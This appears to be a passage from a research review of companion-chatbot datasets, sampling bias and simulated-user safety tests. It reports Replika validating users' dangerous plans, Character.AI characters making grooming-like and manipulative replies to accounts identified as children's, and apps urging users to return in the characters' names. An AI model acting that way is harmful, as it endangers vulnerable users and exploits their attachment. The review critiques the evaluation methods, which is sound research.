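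Real messages aren't independent, and emotional conversations often run longer. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) examined 3,201 conversations supplied by the company behind Cleverbot, an older companion chatbot. Users expressed loneliness in 5.6% of the conversations, and these were more than twice as long as the others, so they would contain at least 10% of the messages. A dataset that keeps only long conversations would therefore make loneliness look more common than it is across all conversations, even if nobody selected for content.

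On Reddit, events on the apps also change the denominator. *Technically Love* found separate clusters of posts about chats that wouldn't load, companions that had disappeared, and filters. A surge of such posts after a bad update would lower the share of posts about romance, even if people had just as many romantic conversations.

The sources count different units, but they still support a few broad conclusions. Romance is common in both the donated Character.AI sessions and the app's cards. Violent or otherwise dark themes are less common in both, but far from rare. Sexual fiction also appears in WildChat, where nobody supplied a romantic character, and Gupta and colleagues found that it often overlaps with fan fiction and other storytelling. These findings justify including all of these kinds of content in a set of test cases, but not using a ratio, such as two romantic tests for every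 violent one, to describe companion-app use.

A fair comparison of proportions would need the same classifier, the same definitions and the same amount of text from every session. For example, researchers could take the first ten messages after each greeting, exclude shorter sessions from both collections, and report the share of excerpts that include romance. They could then repeat the analysis with the first 50 messages. This would keep long sessions from showing more romance just because they contain more text, but it would miss themes that develop late, so it is best used as a check on the full-session figures. Only Zhang and colleagues could run the classifier on the donated chats.

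### How publication distorts an average

Selection bias in an average depends on how the chance of publication varies between sessions and whether that variation is related to what the researcher is measuring. Let Y be the number of messages in a session and p the chance that the session ends up in a public dataset. E[ ] means the average over all sessions on the app, published or not.

The researcher wants E[Y]. In a public dataset, each session counts in proportion to its chance of being there, so a large dataset's average will be close to

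E[pY] / E[p]

The bias is the difference between this and the true average:

E[pY] / E[p] − E[Y] = (E[pY] − E[p]E[Y]) / E[p] = Cov(Y, p) / E[p]

Cov(Y, p), the covariance of length and publication, is positive if longer sessions are more likely to be published, negative if shorter ones are, and zero if the two have no linear relationship.

Consider an invented app with 100,000 sessions. The numbers are for illustration and don't describe any real service.

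| | Short sessions | Long sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Number on the app | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| Average messages | 20 | 200 |
| Chance of publication | 0.1% | 1% |
| Number published | 90 | 100 |

The true average is 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 200 = 38 messages. The published average is (90 × 20 + 100 × 200) / 190, or about 115. The formula gives the same result. The average chance of publication is 0.0019 and its covariance with length is 0.1458, so the bias is 0.1458 / 0.0019, or about 77 messages. Adding that to 38 gives 115.

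The bias comes from users publishing the two kinds of session at different rates, not from the dataset's small size. If they published both at 0.1%, the dataset would be even smaller, but its average would be about right, apart from random error.

The same formula works for content. If Y is 1 for a romantic session and 0 for any other, E[Y] is the share of sessions that are romantic. A dataset can be biased for one measure and not for another. If users withheld romantic chats but otherwise published long and short ones equally often, the average length would still be about right, provided romantic chats were about as long as others. But romance and length are probably correlated, so selection on either would tend to distort both measures.

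For PIPPA, even the sign of the covariance is unknown. Contributors may have favoured long role-plays because those seemed more useful for training. Or the upload script may have made it easy to send everything, including chats abandoned after a greeting, in which case most of the selection was in who contributed rather than in which chats they sent. Comparing PIPPA with donated chats can't resolve this, because donated chats have their own selection bias. A difference between the two averages could come from either bias or from a real difference between the groups.

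### Reweighting and what it needs

If the researcher knows each session's chance of publication, the remedy is to weight every published session by 1/p. In the example, each short session gets a weight of 1,000 and each long one a weight of 100. The 90 short sessions then stand for 90,000 and the 100 long ones for 10,000:

(90,000 × 20 + 10,000 × 200) / 100,000 = 38

The correction makes the estimate less precise. The effective sample size, commonly calculated as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, is about 110 for these 190 sessions. The loss of precision becomes severe when some groups are very unlikely to publish, because a single session with a weight of 50,000 could determine the result.

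Weighting cannot correct a coverage gap, such as minors in an adults-only collection, because p is 0 and 1/p is undefined. Suppose the app also has 10,000 private sessions that average 500 messages and that nobody would ever publish. The true average would rise to 80, but the weighted average of the published sessions would stay at 38.

Nobody knows p for hobbyist logs, but a researcher can still reweight by comparing the composition of the dataset with that of the app. In the example, long sessions are 53% of the published dataset and 10% of the app's sessions, so each gets a weight of 10/53, or about 0.19. Short sessions each get 90/47, or about 1.9. The ratio is ten to one, as before, so the corrected average is again 38. Instead of p, this method needs the share of the app's sessions that are long, which the company could provide.

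That question is useless for estimating average length, because a company that could answer it could also supply the average. The method is useful when the known field is something else, such as the character or the user's age. It assumes that, within each group defined by those fields, published sessions resemble unpublished ones. If 20-year-olds who publish have longer chats than other 20-year-olds, weighting by age won't correct the difference.

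The fields that would help most are missing from the logs, from the app's published figures, or from both:

| Field | In public logs | Benchmark for companion apps |
|---|---|---|
| Character | PIPPA's original files | Interaction totals on Character.AI's public pages |
| Character category | PIPPA's original files | No app-wide distribution |
| Session length | Most logs, after any editing | Rows released by Chai; no published distribution for Character.AI |
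| User's age | Not recorded | Vague statement about generations |
| Time or sessions per user | Not in PIPPA | Company averages for loosely defined groups |

Character is the most promising field for reweighting. PIPPA's original files include character identifiers, and the two large surveys of Character.AI recorded interaction totals. A researcher could look up PIPPA's 1,254 characters in the surveys and give more weight to sessions with those that are underrepresented relative to their popularity. This might correct some of the tilt towards anime. But the totals date from two years after PIPPA, and it is unclear whether they count messages or chats. Millions of other characters have no sessions in PIPPA. The weights would also adjust only for which characters people chose. If only Pygmalion enthusiasts had uploaded chats with a popular mafia boyfriend character, that character's typical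 users would still be missing.

Companies rarely share companion-app conversations, but Irvine and colleagues announced the public release of 50 million partial conversations from Chai, which they had used to train the model that picks engaging replies. Each row ends with a chatbot reply and records its position in the conversation, how many messages the user sent afterwards and whether the user asked for a different reply. A conversation with 50 replies therefore appears 50 times. Keeping only the rows for first replies would count each conversation once, and the number of later messages would give its length. This would provide a length benchmark from a real companion app without relying on volunteers. However, the benchmark would describe Chai in its early years, and the listed annotations don't include the user's age or attachment.

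Karnam and colleagues' comparison shows the limits of matching. The WildChat users they selected had about 418 conversations each, close to the 461 for people who donated their ChatGPT histories. But selecting similarly active users closed only about a fifth of the original gap in conversation length. The rest of the gap presumably came from differences that the entry rules didn't capture, such as WildChat users' habit of pasting a revised prompt into a new chat.

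When the publication rates are uncertain, a range reflects that uncertainty better than a single corrected figure. Suppose the researcher in the invented example knew only that long sessions were between 5 and 20 times as likely to be published as short ones. The true average could then be anywhere from 29 to 53 messages, which is still far more informative than the uncorrected average of 115. For PIPPA, nobody has estimated how much more likely long sessions were to be uploaded, or whether they were more likely at all. A short survey could provide a rough estimate by asking role-players how many chats they have, how long those chats are and which they have published.

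## Simulated companion users and the logs behind them

Real companion chats are hard to get, so safety researchers often produce their own. Some describe a user, have a language model play that person, and record how a companion chatbot replies. Others play the user themselves. Either way, the rate of harmful replies depends partly on how the invented user writes and what they bring up.

### Nine invented users on Replika

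*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) tested Replika with nine simulated users. Eight had depression, generalised anxiety, post-traumatic stress disorder or an eating disorder, with one man and one woman for each condition. The ninth was an incel, a member of an online subculture of men who resent women for rejecting them.

Three language models drafted a description of each user, and a clinical psychologist picked the most suitable draft. Gemini 2.5 Flash then played the users. Juneja and Lomidze chose it from seven models partly because it rarely broke character to give safety warnings. The simulated users also filled in standard questionnaires, and their scores matched their conditions. This shows that the model could answer questionnaires in line with the descriptions, but not that people with depression write to Replika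 the way the simulated users do.

Each simulated user had a paid account with a Replika boyfriend or girlfriend. Companion apps can behave differently on new accounts, so the test began with a "getting to know you" phase of 40 exchanges, in which the user talked about family, work and hobbies as if on a first date. Nine scenarios followed, each about 15 exchanges long. In one, a user with an eating disorder vowed to skip meals and asked for support. A second program checked each message against the user's description and the scenario, and the simulator had to rewrite about a quarter of its drafts.

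The paper's "1,674 persona-Replika dialogues" are pairs of messages. Nine simulated users each went through nine scenarios, so there are only 81 scenario conversations, plus the introductions. The published harm rate of 62.5% for one eating-disorder scenario works out to 20 of 32 replies, from two conversations.

Overall, GPT-5 labelled 15.2% of Replika's replies harmful, although the paper's breakdown by type of user implies about 14%. Most of these replies were warm. Replika supported or echoed the user in 91% of its replies, including when the user planned to do something dangerous. GPT-5 agreed with human readers on 86.8% of a sample of 250 pairs, but labelling every reply harmless would have scored about as well if the sample had the same share of harmful replies as the full set.

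The overall rate of harmful replies also depends heavily on the script. The simulated users stated a risky plan or request in about 12% of their messages, and 66% of Replika's replies to those messages were harmful, compared with about 7% of its other replies. If real users did so in 1% of their messages and Replika responded the same way, the overall rate would be about 8%.

When Juneja and Lomidze repeated the test on Character.AI, the rate was 35.7%. They used two fairly neutral romantic characters and avoided ones such as "Alice the Bully". This choice makes the comparison with Replika fairer but leaves out the jealous and abusive characters that are popular on Character.AI.

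### The rule against narration

The simulated users could write only direct speech, in at most two to four sentences. They couldn't write actions such as "I take her hand and smile", which role-players often mix with speech. Their messages averaged 34 words, compared with 20.5 for real users in the donated transcripts that Nguyen and colleagues analysed. The comparison is rough because those transcripts exclude pure role-play.

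The rule matters most in the scenario where a user brings a knife into sexual role-play, which accounted for about three in ten of all the harmful replies. In one example from the labelling instructions, the companion fetches the knife in a narrated action, but the simulated user could only talk about it. If both sides had been allowed to narrate, Replika might have been more likely to continue, or some replies might have been easier for the classifier to identify as fiction.

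*VERA-MH* (2026), a safety test for conversations about mental health, also criticizes narration. Its early simulated users sometimes described states of mind between asterisks, which the paper describes as unlike real conversations with chatbots. Excluding narration may be right for simulating users of a general assistant, but it would be a poor rule for Character.AI.

PIPPA could improve the Replika test in this respect. It shows how Character.AI users combine speech and action, how short their messages can be, and how they move between scenes, but it couldn't show how someone with an eating disorder confides in a companion, because its records don't identify anyone's health conditions.

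### CompanionSim's short conversations

*CompanionSim* (Anthis, Díaz and Shelby, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to play both the user and the chatbot. It combined 16 kinds of chatbot behaviour with seven uses and generated 20 conversations for each of the 112 combinations, 2,240 in total. The behaviours included claiming a romance with the user, claiming to have emotions and, as a control, no special behaviour. The uses included factual questions, banter and emotional expression, but not role-play.

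For each conversation, the model received three user messages and three chatbot messages to imitate, drawn from WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M, ShareGPT, Replika chats posted on Reddit, and a collection of empathetic conversations between people. It also received random details, such as the user's mood or hobby. The model tended to write far longer messages than people do, so the instructions specified "short", "very short" or "extremely short" messages.

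Public logs influence only the style of CompanionSim. Anthis and colleagues say they wanted systematic coverage of the behaviours "rather than a representative distribution of real-world use". CompanionSim has an equal number of conversations for each combination, which is useful for comparing behaviours but can't show how often a companion claims to love its user in real use.

Participants rated the simulated chatbots slightly more natural than those in 70 real conversations. They were asked only about the chatbot, so the ratings don't show whether the simulated users were realistic. The real conversations were also an odd comparison group, since 39 came from the Replika forum, 30 were between two people, and one came from ShareGPT. The Replika chats scored lowest, so a high naturalness rating evidently doesn't mean a conversation is typical of a companion app.

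The main finding, from a study of 3,646 people in four countries, was that companionship behaviours slightly reduced how much participants liked and trusted the chatbots. But the participants were reading a stranger's conversation of four, six or eight messages. Someone who has talked to the same character for months might welcome an endearment that seems false to an outsider.

Hobbyist logs could help simulators with more than style. Even the longest CompanionSim conversation is shorter than PIPPA's median session of 10 messages. PIPPA's longer sessions would give a simulator examples of stories that develop, stall and change direction, but they wouldn't show how often each behaviour naturally occurs on today's apps.

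### Adults posing as children

In ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025), adult testers posed as children on Character.AI. The advocacy group and its partner, Heat Initiative, invented five children aged 12 to 15, drawing on documented chats between children and Character.AI, profiles of real children, and advice from parents and online safety experts. Each child's account listed the child's age, except the 12-year-old's, which listed 13, the minimum at the time.

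The testers chose 10 characters to suit each child's interests and talked to each character for 15 minutes, giving the child's age within the first five. They then talked for another 30 to 60 minutes with each of the 26 characters that offered ideas, asked questions and responded to new topics. The first round took 12.5 of the roughly 50 hours, so about three quarters of the testing time involved characters selected for being engaging.

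| Type of harm | Replies |
|---|---|
| Grooming and sexual exploitation | 296 |
| Emotional manipulation and addiction | 173 |
| Violence and harm to self or others | 98 |
| Mental health risks | 58 |
| Racism and hate speech | 44 |

The total of 669 works out to about one every five minutes. The categories are broad, and "grooming" includes excessive praise and cuddling as well as sexual activity. Each reply counts separately, so one long scene can add many to the total.

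These results are strong evidence that Character.AI's characters could behave this way towards accounts identified as children's, but weak evidence of how often real children had such conversations. The testers were looking for harm and sometimes introduced sensitive subjects themselves. In one chat, an adult teacher character hinted at romantic feelings for a 12-year-old, and the tester then returned the feelings and offered to change schools so that they could be together. A real child might have done the same, changed the subject or closed the app.

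ParentsTogether Action also published the full transcripts, so other researchers could count how often the tester or the character raised each subject. Hobbyist logs could give testers a better idea of pacing, such as how many messages role-players exchange before a romance begins. But they can't show what a 13-year-old would disclose, because they don't identify minors.

Using experts to judge realism doesn't fully solve this problem. For *SAFE-Teen* (2026), clinicians wrote scenarios for simulated teenagers and helped check whether the replies sounded realistic. Clinicians know a lot about what teenagers say to them, but teenagers may write differently to a favourite character.

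When the Character.AI testers stopped replying, they received notifications and emails in the characters' names urging them to return. All of the testers felt some compulsion to continue longer than they had intended. Chat logs usually leave out such messages, so a hobbyist log might show that a user came back without showing that the app had prompted them.

### What a few hours can't reproduce

None of these tests reproduces attachment over months. In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) asked 102 adults to use role-play companions for a week and then stop for a week. Participants who began with more depression, loneliness or social anxiety tended to feel better during use, but some had worse depressive symptoms after they stopped. A simulation includes a week without the companion only if a researcher adds one and specifies how the user feels during it.

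Behnam and colleagues point out that conversations generated with an invented long history usually revolve around the memories they are meant to test, so nearly every message depends on the past. Few messages did in the ten real relationships they studied. Long hobbyist logs could help simulators refer back less often, but they don't record how the user felt between sessions.

### Checking simulated users against real ones

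Simulated users in other settings have consistent faults. In a customer-service test, *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) found that the median simulated message was 111 words long, compared with 19 for real messages. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026) found that models prompted to act as users reveal much more of the user's goal in their first message than people do. *PRISM-X* (2026) measured sycophancy on a 10-point scale, on which simulated users averaged 3.41 and real users 1.18. In a companion test, simulated users like these would probably confide too early and object too little.

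Length alone is not a sufficient check. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), simulated and human users had similar numbers of turns and words per turn, but the simulated ones used polite expressions such as "please" and "thank you" about twice as often. A check for companion tests should therefore cover at least four features:

| Feature | What to count | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Message length | Words in each user message | Compare the spread as well as the median |
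| Session length | Messages before the user stops | Let the simulated user leave at any time |
| Narration | Share of user messages that describe actions | Use similar characters in both groups |
| Who raises a topic | Whether it first appears in the greeting, a reply or a user message | Compare the same number of messages |

Researchers should compare simulated messages separately with hobbyist logs, such as PIPPA, and with donated chats. Suppose the simulated messages had a median of 30 words, PIPPA's had 8 and the donated ones had 12. The simulated messages would be too long by either standard, and the differences between uploaders and donors would hardly matter. If the simulated median were 10, between the other two, there would be no clear reason to make the messages longer or shorter. Comparing two random halves of the donors would show how much real groups differ by chance.

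PIPPA is easier to use for the first comparison because its records include the characters' descriptions. A researcher can therefore give a simulated user the same character and greeting that a real person had. The donated transcripts that Chu and colleagues used don't include the characters' settings.

The donated chats should keep their role-play, or the narration count will be far too low. If donors removed sensitive passages, researchers could make simulated users too cautious about distress.

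### Has anyone done this?

A non-exhaustive search found no published study that compares simulated companion users with both hobbyist logs and donated chats on these four features. Two research efforts come close but use other data.

*Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) had volunteers chat with role-playing chatbots and trained a simulated user on those conversations. It then replayed parts of real sessions and asked a judge to choose between the person's next message and the simulated one. This tests individual messages well, but small differences in pacing could still build up over a whole session.

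The other effort used chats from a live companion service. *CompanionBench* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated user partly on real Chinese conversations, mostly with young women, after removing minors' records. A follow-up, *Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026), compared simulated conversations with 999 real sessions and tested whether people could tell them apart. The real sessions all contained something personal to disclose, so they don't represent ordinary use. The benchmark's conversations are fixed at 20 turns, so session length can't be compared fairly.

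The follow-up also shows that the choice of simulated user can affect the results. When the researchers replaced their simulator with a general model prompted to play the user, the ranking of 12 chatbots barely changed, but every chatbot scored higher. When they instead trained the simulator without information about when each user would open up, the ranking changed without a detectable change in the chatbots' scores. A safety test could therefore rank companion apps correctly but give the wrong rate of harm, or the reverse.

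The Stanford-led team could do its half of the check without releasing any donated chats, by running the four counts on its own servers and publishing the distributions. Other researchers could run the same counts on PIPPA.
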